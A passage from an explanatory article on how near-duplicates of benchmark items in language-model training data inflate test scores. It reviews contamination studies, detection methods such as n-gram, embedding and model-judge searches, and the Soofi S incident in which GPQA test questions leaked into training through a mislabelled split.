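The factor (1 − s) appears because a near-duplicate can raise the score only on items the model would not have solved by skill. A benchmark counts a solved item once, even if the model had two ways of reaching the answer. If s is 0.90 and nothing else changes, the score is 0.92 and the inflation is 2 points. If s is 0.98, the inflation is 0.4 points. In PCR, by contrast, leftover genomes add the same number of templates however much true cDNA the tube contains.

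Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, provide some support for this factor. They compared two 8-billion-weight models trained in the same way, except that one model's training data also included test items, each appearing between 1 and 256 times. They then assembled simulated tests from items of known difficulty. Contamination made little difference when the contaminated items were easy for the clean model, because a model would have answered them correctly anyway, but it turned wrong answers into right ones when the items were hard.

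Their result also shows a weakness in the formula, which assumes that near-duplicates are equally common among easy and hard items. In the example, 50 of the 100 items have one. If all 50 were among the 60 items that the model can solve by skill, the score would stay at 0.60. If they included all 40 items that it can't solve by skill, near-duplicates would let it solve 16 more and the score would be 0.76. For CodeForces, a benchmark of competition programming, Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in the training data. Where that pattern holds, the formula tends to overstate the inflation.

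The formula also can't account for cases where training on near-duplicates lowers scores, because r and g are probabilities and A can therefore never fall below s. When Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned a model on heavily altered puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, its accuracy fell from 36.9% to about 28%. They tentatively suggest that the altered puzzles and their worked solutions differed too much from the originals. Similarly, in the breast cancer experiment, genomic DNA containing pseudogenes delayed the PCR signal from RPLP0 instead of adding to it.

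### Five predictions

If the comparison holds, we cannot tell from a score alone what produced it, because the formula has one result and several unknowns. A score of 0.68 could come from the model in the example, from a model with s = 0.68 and no near-duplicates, or from one with s = 0.50 and a lot of help from near-duplicates. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that benchmarks combine the ability to pass a particular kind of exam with the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, so two similar scores may deserve different amounts of confidence.

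Inflated scores can still rank models correctly. If d and r are the same for every model and g is 0, near-duplicates remove the same fraction of each model's failures (a fifth, in the example), so the ranking stays the same. If d or r differs between models, the ranking may change. For example, a model with s = 0.65 and no near-duplicates would rank below the model that scores 0.68 with a skill of 0.60.

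Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for such reversals among 47 public models on four benchmarks. They ranked the models on the original items and again on paraphrases. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. A model that had learned an item's content and not just its wording might do equally well on both versions, so paraphrases alone could miss some contamination. But a ranking based on newly written items also correlated with the original ranking, at 0.972.

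The second prediction is that an inexact match is enough, just as a primer can bind to a pseudogene that differs at one or two nucleotides. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, tested this with 2,048 invented database and programming tasks. Each task displays a unique code and four possible values, but only a private list records which value goes with the code, so a model can't work out the answer through skill. For each task type, Singh finetuned two copies of each of two models, giving one copy the answers for half the tasks of that type and the other copy the answers for the rest. Singh could then compare, for every task, a copy that had seen the answer with one that had not.

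Models that had not seen the answer scored about 25%, as expected from guessing among four values. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task. The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points), and it remained when he restructured the database or the programming interface (2.8 to 5.6 points). But the code that identified each task stayed the same in every version. In PCR terms, the altered tasks are more like templates that mismatch the primer in the middle but match it perfectly at the 3′ end, where mismatches matter most.

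Schaeffer and colleagues found no such tolerance. With about 100 copies of the MATH test set in the training data, their models' scores on the original problems jumped to the maximum. On reworded problems with the same numbers, the models scored at most 0.04%, even with 316 copies. The models had up to 344 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and could solve almost no MATH problems by skill. Perhaps a model needs some ability in a subject before it can recognise a familiar problem in different words.

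More copies should also distort the score more. Xiao and Cheng examined models that other researchers had deliberately finetuned on leaked test items. They measured how much better each model did on the original items than on paraphrases, then subtracted the same difference for a clean model. This advantage averaged about 6 points after one pass through the leaked items and 19 points after the standard amount of training. For models finetuned only on the benchmarks' legitimate training problems, it was about −1 point. The direction agrees with the prediction, although the results varied widely within each group of eight contaminated models and the measure misses any gain that carries over to the paraphrases.

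A stricter version of this claim is that each extra copy would multiply r by a constant factor, as in PCR, until r approached its limit of 1. If one copy gave r = 0.01 and each further copy multiplied it by 1.5, ten copies would give about 0.38. If each copy instead added 0.01, ten would give 0.10.

Hesse's causal condition makes this the least promising of the five predictions. In PCR, every new copy becomes a template, but a training example does not produce more training examples. One might expect each further copy to matter less, since training has less left to correct as a model gets better at predicting a repeated text. But in the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, scores barely moved with up to ten copies and then rose steeply. Gradual learning could produce this pattern without multiplication. Even one copy improved the models' predictions of the solution text, but a score that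 counts only correct final answers can hide such gains until the model can reproduce a solution through to its answer.

The last prediction is that the decoy contains none of the quantity being measured. A pseudogene adds nothing to the true amount of a gene's mRNA, however many copies PCR makes of it. If what a model retains from a near-duplicate likewise adds nothing to the skill being tested, g should be 0, and the near-duplicate should not raise the model's score on a control benchmark, a second test of the same skill. Singh's tasks meet this requirement by design, since knowing which value belongs to an arbitrary code is useless for anything else. The models that had memorised MATH also failed when Schaeffer and colleagues changed the numbers in the problems but kept the wording.

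An ordinary near-duplicate, such as a worked solution to a programming problem, may teach a model a method that is useful for other problems. After Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned a model on semantic duplicates of MBPP items, its accuracy on HumanEval, another benchmark of short Python programs, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. Wei and colleagues would not correct for gains on other items, because they regard them as part of generalization. On that view, a near-duplicate can act as a decoy for one item while also helping the model learn to solve others.

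## How common are near-duplicates of test items in training data?

How much near-duplicates can inflate a benchmark score depends partly on the share of test items that have one in the training data (d in the formula above). Some published searches flag only a few documents in a million, while one found a semantic duplicate for every item on a benchmark. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers counted as a match and how thoroughly they searched. The origin of the near-duplicates also matters, because a search that works well for copied text can be useless for rewritten text.

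### How near-duplicates get in

Many near-duplicates have no connection with the benchmark. MBPP's tasks are ordinary programming exercises that people were solving long before they became a test. One task asks for a function that reverses only the vowels in a string. Spiesberger and colleagues found the same exercise in a Java file dated 2018, three years before MBPP came out. Another task asks for the volume of a sphere, and the training data contained a one-line C++ function that computes it. It is debatable whether such common exercises should count as contamination.

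Developers also create near-duplicates when they use language models to rewrite existing text as additional training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic pretraining data. The K2 team also used public web collections from NVIDIA. About three quarters of the tokens it kept from them were rephrased pages, translations into English, or model-generated questions and answers based on web pages. If an original page quoted a test question, rewriting the page could produce several versions of the question that share little of its wording.

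Translation has the same effect. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA generated about 2.8 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages, mostly by translating English documents, but used only a small part of it for the models in the report. Among the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues classified, only 1.0% of the MBPP pairs and 1.6% of the CodeForces pairs differed mainly in human language. More of the MBPP pairs, 7.9%, differed mainly in programming language.

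Practice tasks for agents are a newer source of near-duplicates. An agent benchmark gives the model a working computer and a job to do on it, and developers generate practice jobs in bulk. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the screening of about 9 million finetuning examples at Amazon. A first round of word matching removed 3,529 of them. Of these, 3,321 (94%) matched Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of working at the command line, and all 3,321 came from the same synthetic collection of terminal tasks.

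Overlap can also arise without anyone copying the test. The K2 team turned pull requests, which are proposed code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub, into practice tasks for its models. SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of coding agents, also takes its tasks from real fixes on GitHub, so a practice task could involve the same bug as a test item.

### Soofi S and the wrong label

Benchmark data usually comes in parts called splits, typically one labelled "train" for training and one labelled "test" for evaluation. A developer who trusts the labels can end up training on test data, as happened with Soofi S, an open German and English model with about 30 billion weights. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) disclosed the mistake in a revised version of their report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*.

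The late stage of Soofi S's pretraining, called annealing, used more carefully chosen data than the earlier stage. This data included QA-base, a dataset meant to contain English and German paraphrases of questions from the training splits of 25 standard benchmarks. Training splits exist for this kind of use, and QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the annealing data.

GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, has no training split. Its whole test set carries the default label "train" on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets. The program that built QA-base selected splits by name, so it took the test questions, and the finished dataset contained paraphrases of them in English and machine-translated German.

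The model came out in July 2026. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported on 13 July that the model beat one of identical architecture by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and attributed the lead to the German training recipe. Soon afterwards, outsiders looking through the published QA-base data noticed the paraphrased GPQA questions. The team confirmed the finding and had published the revised report by 24 July.

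Nothing during training had revealed the contamination. The GPQA-Diamond score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 over the annealing phase, with no visible jump when the contaminated data was introduced. This 11-point gain looked normal because scores on other tests rose too, by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Some of the gain may have been real, and Droste and colleagues report no comparison run without the leaked questions, so the gain is not an estimate of the inflation.

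The team went through the rest of QA-base and found the same fault with three more benchmarks (TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling), none of which it had used to evaluate the model. It removed GPQA from all its results and recomputed the averages of all 16 models in the comparison. It also withdrew a group of held-out tests that had included GPQA. The team reported that the rankings stayed the same.

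To prevent a repeat, the team now checks each dataset against a list of approved splits, based on the original researchers' descriptions. It also searches its final training data for word sequences that appear in its tests. The list is probably the more important change, since a word search could easily have missed paraphrased questions.

Members of the project told The Decoder that the episode showed the value of openness, and they have a point. Outsiders found the leak because they could read the data. A developer with private data could make the same mistake without anyone outside knowing.

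### Searching for shared words

Searching training data for near-duplicates is a bit like in silico PCR, the computer search of a genome for places where primers could bind. The usual method looks for shared n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. For example, "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere" has ten words, so it contains three 8-grams. The program indexes the n-grams from every test item, then searches the training documents for them. When it finds a match, it measures how much of the test item appears in the document and removes the document if the overlap exceeds a threshold.

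The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a tool that saves time by checking sequences at regular intervals and extending any match in both directions. The K2 team adapted this tool to look for 8-token sequences, and its scoring gives rare sequences more weight than common ones. Chang and colleagues took about 20 evenly spaced 8-word phrases from each test item and dropped any training example that contained at least half of them.

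This method is fast enough for trillions of tokens, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) says it dominates in practice because it is simple and scalable. But changing one word can defeat it. Replacing "find" with "compute" in the sphere task breaks all three 8-word sequences, because each contains that word. Shorter sequences would survive more edits, but they would also match many unrelated texts. For example, "Write a function to find" could begin many programming exercises.

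Even matching on 8-word sequences produces false positives. In the Amazon data, 11,874 examples seemed to match SWE-bench Verified, but the matches came from routine testing code in a single task. Chang and colleagues judged the matches harmless and kept the examples.

### Searching for similar meaning

An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Training makes the arrows for related texts point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows align, and is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if their directions have little in common. To search for near-duplicates, one embeds every training text and every test item, compares each test item with every training text, and keeps the pairs with the highest similarity.

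Embeddings can find a paraphrase that shares no phrase with the original. Chang and colleagues checked their mathematics and science benchmarks with an exhaustive search for shared 8-word phrases, which found 26 contaminated pairs, and with embeddings followed by manual review, which found another 42. Most of the 68 were verbatim or lightly reformatted problems from the 2024 AIME, so embeddings can help even when the text has barely changed.

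Embedding text takes a lot of computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end chips to embed 260 GB, nearly all of it from a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The full data would have taken roughly a hundred times as long. Embeddings can also closely match texts that are similar in topic or style but pose different problems. Apart from outright copies, most of the closest matches to ZebraLogic's puzzles were much easier puzzles of the same type.

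No similarity threshold cleanly separates duplicates from unrelated text. In the same search, almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were semantic duplicates, while between 60% and 85% of pairs above 0.8 were. A strict threshold therefore misses many real duplicates in the middle of the range, and a loose one includes a lot of unrelated text.

### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can compare a test problem with a training problem and assess whether solving one would solve the other. Spiesberger and colleagues had a model classify each pair as nearly identical, the same task in other words, or more loosely related. Unlike word matching, this method can detect that a Java program and a Python program do the same thing.

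The judge is far too slow to run on every pair, so another method has to choose the candidates first. Any duplicate that this method ranks too low never reaches the judge. The judge can also reject most of the candidates it receives. In the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), it kept about a third of what embeddings had flagged for the BigBenchHard benchmark in one training dataset and about a fiftieth in another.

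Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the judge's errors. The judge accepted at least 96% of pairs they considered identical or equivalent. It did worse when the test item was a special case of the training problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of pairs in any category they considered non-duplicates.

Some of the accepted pairs are debatable. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. The pipeline matched it with a training problem about finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second, but the training problem would help only a model that made this substitution.

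### What a search of Olmo 3's data found

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the 1% sample of pretraining text and all of Olmo 3's finetuning and reinforcement learning data. For each test item and each of five training datasets, they took candidates from the 0.1% of texts most similar to the item and passed up to 100 of them to the judge. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs the judge accepted.

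Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data, as did 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems. No duplicates were found for MuSR, a benchmark that includes long, computer-generated murder mysteries, and none of its items had a similarity above about 0.4 to anything in the data. Near-duplicates seem much more common for tests that resemble everyday exercises than for tests with an unusual format.

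Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge misses some duplicates. But false matches would inflate the figures. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated candidates, an item with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. The second check should have removed many such errors. The conclusion for MBPP looks safe anyway, because the closest match was already a duplicate for about 90% of the items. The conclusion for CodeForces is less secure, because the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the items, and the figure reached 75.9% only as they examined more candidates.

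They also estimated how often duplicates occur. In a random sample from the 0.1% of training texts most similar to MBPP items, 40% were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training texts for a given item. This looks high for ordinary web text, because it would mean 140,000 duplicates of a single exercise among the roughly 350 million texts they compared with each item. They drew equal numbers of candidates from datasets of very different sizes, so the average may mostly reflect the smaller finetuning sets.

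The figures below show the share of confirmed duplicate pairs that each standard filter would have removed, which is the most useful result for developers.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character matches, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-word sequences, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

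No single filter removed more than about 6.5%, mainly because most of the duplicates share little wording with the test items. Of the CodeForces pairs, 63.2% had different problem statements but needed the same algorithm. Another 15.3% were nearly word-for-word restatements, and even all the filters together removed fewer pairs than that.

The table probably makes word matching look somewhat worse than it is. Before the search began, the Olmo team had run its own filter on the data for midtraining, a late stage of pretraining, removing some of the duplicates that word matching can catch.

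The failure with ZebraLogic was much simpler. The data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set, although the Olmo team reported a ZebraLogic score for the model. Word matching finds exact copies well, so probably nobody had searched this dataset for ZebraLogic's items. *Olmo 3* explains that the team concentrated on midtraining because models seem to memorise most near the end of training, but reinforcement learning comes later still. The team has since fixed the error.

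### What developers do now

For years, the standard way to check training data for test items was to match words. Spiesberger and colleagues looked at nine model reports published between 2020 and 2025. The reports named only methods that compare wording. Only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentioned a search by meaning, and it gave no details.

Some developers still rely on word matching alone. *FLUX* (2026) searched about 62 million documents for items from nine benchmarks and flagged 243 documents, or about four in a million. The developers describe the remaining data as free of contamination, but a search for shared wording cannot establish that.

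The K2 team is more careful about the limits of its search. It scanned its training data for 208 benchmarks and removed matches for the 18 on which it reports results. It had removed 88,625 documents and still had to remove another 8,462 from two datasets it had not finished. Two benchmarks, MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, accounted for 84.6% of the matches removed so far. Most matches were nearly exact copies, as expected, because the team states that the search will not find paraphrased or translated test items. This is a serious gap because the training data contains so much rephrased and translated text. For example, the search found no matches for GPQA-Diamond, but it could have missed paraphrases like those in QA-base.

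NVIDIA's procedure for Nemotron 3.5 combines all three methods. It reduces each training example to its problem statement, then compares that statement with every question from 30 benchmarks, using both n-grams and embeddings. A language model checks the closest matches for copies, paraphrases, or leaked answers and methods, and treats similar style alone as harmless. NVIDIA removes an example only if the model rates the contamination as severe.

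To test the procedure, NVIDIA made more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from GPQA-Diamond and a newer version of Terminal-Bench, with changes ranging from typing errors to paraphrases and translations. The judge detected 79.1% of the GPQA-Diamond variants and 87.5% of the Terminal-Bench ones. It wrongly flagged only one of a similar number of unrelated questions from the same fields. All the variants came from the test questions themselves, so the result may not apply to problems that people wrote independently.

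The procedure removed 20,671 examples from the real data, about 0.09% of the total. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes this check only for the data used after pretraining, so it does not show how many near-duplicates were in the much larger pretraining data.

### Why the rates don't compare

The K2 team's search removed 24 documents that matched MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more test cases. In a sample of Olmo 3's data, Spiesberger and colleagues found a semantic duplicate of every MBPP item. The searches used different criteria, so these results don't show that K2's data was far cleaner. The K2 team counted documents that repeated most of an item's wording, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues counted any problem whose solution would also solve the item. Their search would count the C++ function for the volume of a sphere, which K2's would almost certainly miss.

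The measured rate also depends on how many matches are checked. The CodeForces figure would have been 28.4% instead of 75.9% if Spiesberger and colleagues had checked only the closest match. The developers did not search the same kind of text either. Olmo 3's pretraining data contains relatively few deliberately rephrased documents, so Spiesberger and colleagues expect the true rate to be higher in the private data of companies that rephrase documents on a large scale.

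Some reports give the share of training documents that match a test item, while others give the share of test items with a match, and the two can differ greatly. The examples that NVIDIA removed were 0.09% of its post-training data but matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of those it checked. Only the share of test items corresponds to d. Because NVIDIA removed those examples, the 6.0% is closer to what d would have been without the filter than to d for the finished model. It counts only severe matches in the data NVIDIA searched.

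## How similar must a training item be to raise a test score?

A search of the training data can find texts that resemble a test item, but it doesn't measure how much they help a model. In PCR, the effect of a mismatch depends on where it falls. Several research teams have looked for similar patterns in models by training them on some texts that closely resembled the test items and others that shared little with them, then measuring how much the scores rose.

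### Reworded and translated copies

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They used a strong language model to reword the test items of MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, and repeated the rewording whenever a word-matching filter still matched the result to the original. In one GSM8K problem, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day". They also translated MMLU questions into Chinese and HumanEval's Python programs into other programming languages.

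They then finetuned Llama 2 models (CodeLlama models for HumanEval) on the altered items and tested them on the originals. The table shows the results for the models with 13 billion weights. Models trained on the exact test items scored 100%.

| Training items | Score before | Score after | Share of failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reworded | 28.7% | 95.3% | 93% |
| HumanEval, rewritten in Python | 36.0% | 81.1% | 70% |
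| MMLU, reworded | 54.8% | 85.9% | 69% |
| MMLU, translated into Chinese | 54.8% | 80.9% | 58% |
| HumanEval, translated into C | 36.0% | 48.2% | 19% |

The last column corresponds to r in the formula for the inflated score. Every test item had a near-duplicate, so d was 1, and r is the share of the model's earlier failures that became successes. Rewording a school mathematics problem reduced r very little, while translating a program into C reduced it by about four fifths.

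Some parts of an item also seem to matter more than others. The MMLU figures in the table come from models trained on items with both the questions and the answer options changed. When Yang and colleagues reworded only the questions, the score was 89.9%, compared with 85.9% when they reworded the options too. When they translated only the questions, it was 93.7%, so translation did not lower the score as long as the options stayed the same. The model may have learned to recognise the options and largely ignore the question.

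The experiment was extreme. The models went through the MMLU items 16 times, and every test item had a counterpart in the training set. Yang and colleagues had no unseen items for comparison, so they could not separate remembered answers from improved skill, and the last column includes both.

Yang and colleagues also found near-duplicates they were unsure how to classify. In a GSM8K test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his dad's age and twice his brother's. The task is to find the sum of the dad's and brother's current ages. A training problem has the same structure, but Diane is 16 and the relations hold when she turns 30. The answers are 50 for Emil's problem and 47 for Diane's, so a model that remembered only Diane's answer would get Emil's wrong, while one that remembered the method could get it right. Yang and colleagues suspected that models trained on such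 pairs mostly memorise solutions, but left the question open.

### Tasks that skill cannot solve

Singh avoided this ambiguity in *LeakScale* by making the answers arbitrary. One Python task, for instance, selects the records whose value reaches a threshold of 3, 5, 7 or 9. Only the private list shows which threshold belongs to the task's code. The model picks a threshold, and a program looks up how a function with that threshold performs on 16 hidden sets of records. Singh kept a task only if every wrong option failed on at least a quarter of the hidden sets.

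Half of the tasks were of this kind, and the other half were database queries. The models were Mistral 7B and the larger Gemma 4 31B. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. Each adapter learned the answers to a different half of the tasks, so comparing the two cancels out the effect of a task's difficulty.

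The design works like a PCR control that contains the pseudogene but not the gene. Skill can't contribute, so any score above the 25% expected from guessing must come from retained answers. The adapters trained without the answers scored within about half a point of 25%. Lyng and colleagues' breast cancer experiment showed that pseudogenes can interfere with a reaction only when the target is also present, which a control without the target would miss. *LeakScale* likewise can't show how a retained answer interacts with real skill.

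Seeing the answer during training raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and rewording the tasks barely reduced that gain. Restructuring the tasks, by renaming the tables and columns of a database or the fields of the Python records, cut the gain from 10.7 to 5.6 points for Gemma on database tasks and from 7.2 to 2.8 points for Mistral on Python tasks. It made no clear difference for Gemma on Python tasks or Mistral on database tasks. Singh trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks, so repeating the training might give somewhat different figures.

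Rewording probably mattered so little because it changed the task text but not the code. Singh taught each answer in two formats, one with the full task and one with only the code and the four options. From the second format, a model could learn which answer belonged to a code without using the task text.

The gains look small given that each answer appeared 64 times in training. Assuming the models guessed the answers they didn't recall, Gemma recalled about 14% of the database answers and Mistral about 4%. The gains are probably small in part because Singh ran the adapters at only 28% to 44% of full strength, so the comparison between versions of a task is more informative than the size of any one gain.

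### Training on half a benchmark

Ordinary test items are not arbitrary, so training on one can improve a model's answers to others. To measure this, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They finetuned Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model on duplicates of one half, then tested it on the original items from both halves. If a duplicate helps only with its own item, accuracy should rise only on the half that was duplicated.

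Spiesberger and colleagues made the semantic duplicates differently for each benchmark. For MuSR, they used 250 murder mysteries that a program had built from logical outlines of the evidence against two suspects. They generated new stories from the same outlines, and in some versions they also changed all the evidence about the innocent suspect. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced the categories, for example by turning colours into shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the tasks and wrote different Python programs that solved them.

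| Training items | Accuracy on seen half | Accuracy on unseen half |
|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (66.0% before finetuning) | | |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| New story, same outline | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| New story, changed evidence | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| **ZebraLogic** (36.9% before finetuning) | | |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| Paraphrased | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| Shuffled, new categories, paraphrased | 28.0% | 28.4% |
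| **MBPP** (46.4% before finetuning) | | |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, training on every kind of duplicate raised accuracy by about 20 points, and accuracy rose as much on the unseen half as on the seen half. The model apparently learned how to solve this type of mystery, with no measurable additional gain from having seen a version of a particular mystery.

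On MBPP, exact duplicates raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half but only 2.4 on the unseen half. Semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. The standard errors are about 3.4 points, so chance could account for some of the gains from semantic duplicates. Still, the results suggest that a model mostly learns particular answers from exact duplicates but learns something from semantic duplicates that it can use on other items.

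The ZebraLogic results are the hardest to explain. Neither paraphrased puzzles nor puzzles with shuffled clues and one other change made much difference. Accuracy fell only when all three changes were combined. It fell about equally on the seen half (8.9 points) and the unseen half (8.5 points), so the training probably disturbed the model's general approach to such puzzles. The unseen half is also not a clean comparison, because about half of ZebraLogic was already in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

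### Texts that are only similar

Spiesberger and colleagues also finetuned the model on the real training texts whose embeddings were closest to those of the test items, excluding duplicates. None of these runs produced a clear gain. MuSR accuracy was 68.6% with texts from one dataset and 65.3% with texts from another, compared with 66.0% before finetuning. MBPP accuracy rose only from 46.4% to 48.8%, and ZebraLogic accuracy fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. They conclude that the gains come from duplication, since similarity alone did not produce them.

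The MBPP result supports this conclusion, although the difference between 48.8% and the 53.6% reached with semantic duplicates on the unseen half could be due to chance. The MuSR result is much weaker evidence, because even the closest texts in Olmo 3's data were not very similar to a MuSR mystery. For ZebraLogic, the many easier puzzles among the closest matches may have taught the model shortcuts that fail on harder ones.

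Results on the unseen half of MuSR are evidence against the conclusion. Training on other mysteries from the same generator raised accuracy on that half by about 20 points, although none of them duplicated an unseen mystery. Apparently, a text that isn't a duplicate can still help if it contains the same kind of problem and a good solution.

Training on a version of one MuSR mystery can raise a model's score on another, whereas in PCR a pseudogene of ACTB does not raise the reading for a different gene, HPRT1.

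### How much comes from the teacher?

Some of the improvement could also come from distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a better reasoner. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on step-by-step reasoning that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote for the duplicates. Opus 4.5 solves 91.6% of the MuSR mysteries.

A repeat of the MuSR experiment used a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%. After three passes through the training data, accuracy was between 85.8% and 87.1% with Opus 4.5's reasoning and between 81.3% and 82.5% with GPT-4.1 mini's. The gain was thus between a fifth and a quarter smaller with the weaker teacher. With both teachers, the model scored somewhat below its teacher.

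This is what one would expect from distillation. But the test doesn't show how much of the remaining gain also comes from imitation, because both teachers were better than Olmo 3 at the start. A more direct test would use the same teacher's reasoning on new mysteries that duplicate nothing in the benchmark. If the gain were just as large, duplication would not be needed to explain it.

Teacher-written reasoning also complicates the comparison with similar texts. Spiesberger and colleagues describe it only for the duplicates. If the similar texts kept their original answers, the two sets differed in solution quality as well as in how closely they matched the test. This can't account for the difference between exact and semantic duplicates on MBPP, though, because both kinds included the teacher's reasoning.

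### Duplicates at an estimated natural rate

Training only on duplicates is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed them into ordinary finetuning data. They replaced 500 of 10,000 examples with semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 items in the seen half. A second version of the data had four exact copies of each item instead, and a clean version had no duplicates. They trained three base models on each version and tested them after ten passes through the data.

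| Model | Half of MuSR | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| | Unseen | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| | Unseen | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| | Unseen | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

On the unseen half, the models trained with semantic duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher than those trained on clean data. Subtracting the gain on the unseen half of the table from the gain on the seen half gives a rough estimate of how much a duplicate helps with its own item. The difference is 23 to 32 points for exact duplicates but only 3 to 6 for semantic ones. Changing the wording and story seems to remove most of the benefit specific to an item and leave the benefit for the benchmark as a whole.

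Spiesberger and colleagues took the rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples from MBPP, and it may be too high even for that benchmark. Simple programming exercises are also probably much more common in training data than murder mysteries. Because the rate applied to each of the 125 items at once, one in twenty training examples was a MuSR mystery.

The number of training passes also matters, especially for Olmo 3. After ten passes, each model had trained on some version of every seen item 40 times. After five passes, Olmo 3 showed no benefit on the unseen half, scoring 56.5% with semantic duplicates and 57.4% with clean data. The gap of 11.4 points after ten passes arose partly because the clean model's accuracy had fallen to 51.0%, about chance for a choice between two suspects. The contaminated model's score after ten passes is 5.0 points above the clean model's score after five.

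The other two models provide stronger evidence. Their clean versions kept improving between the fifth and tenth passes, and after five passes they already scored lower than the contaminated versions on the unseen half. But the clean data contained no MuSR mysteries, so this experiment can't show whether duplicates are more useful than new mysteries of the same type.

### When rewording removes the gain

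Schaeffer and colleagues got a very different result with MATH. Their models had memorised exact copies of the test, but when the problems had new wording or new numbers, scores fell to the level of models that had never seen the test. The best result on the reworded problems was two correct out of 5,000, and it came from models trained without any copies.

These models had apparently learned the solutions as text that follows a particular opening. They had to write out each solution in full, sometimes hundreds of words, and no longer could when the opening changed. This is a much stricter test than choosing one of four values, as in Singh's tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues also trained on the original items and tested on altered ones, the reverse of some other experiments, such as the one by Yang and colleagues.

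The direction can't be the whole explanation. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) also trained models on original items and tested them on altered ones. They finetuned ten models with between 3 and 34 billion weights on the test items of five benchmarks, after checking for signs that the models had already seen those items. In the milder version, they trained for one pass on the test items mixed with 20,000 other examples, and in the stronger version, for three passes on the test items alone.

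They then compared 20 ways of changing the questions, including synonyms, translation, reordered answer options and new questions based on the old ones. For each method, they counted how often contamination changed whether a model got an altered question right. No method was significantly more resistant to contamination than the unchanged test on all five benchmarks. A method could still have worked well on some benchmarks, and the count includes changes due to real learning. Rewording removed the effect of contamination for Schaeffer and colleagues, but this result makes it unlikely that it generally does.

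Model size is one likely reason for the difference. The smallest model that Sun, Wang and colleagues tested had almost nine times as many weights as the largest one from Schaeffer and colleagues. A very weak model may be unable to recognise a reworded problem as equivalent to the one it was trained on. Yang and colleagues' results with reworded GSM8K problems also suggest that size matters, since training fixed 84% of the 7-billion-weight model's failures and 93% of the larger model's. With HumanEval items translated into C, however, both figures were 19%. Singh's larger model was not consistently more tolerant of restructured tasks either, so size probably matters most among the smallest models.

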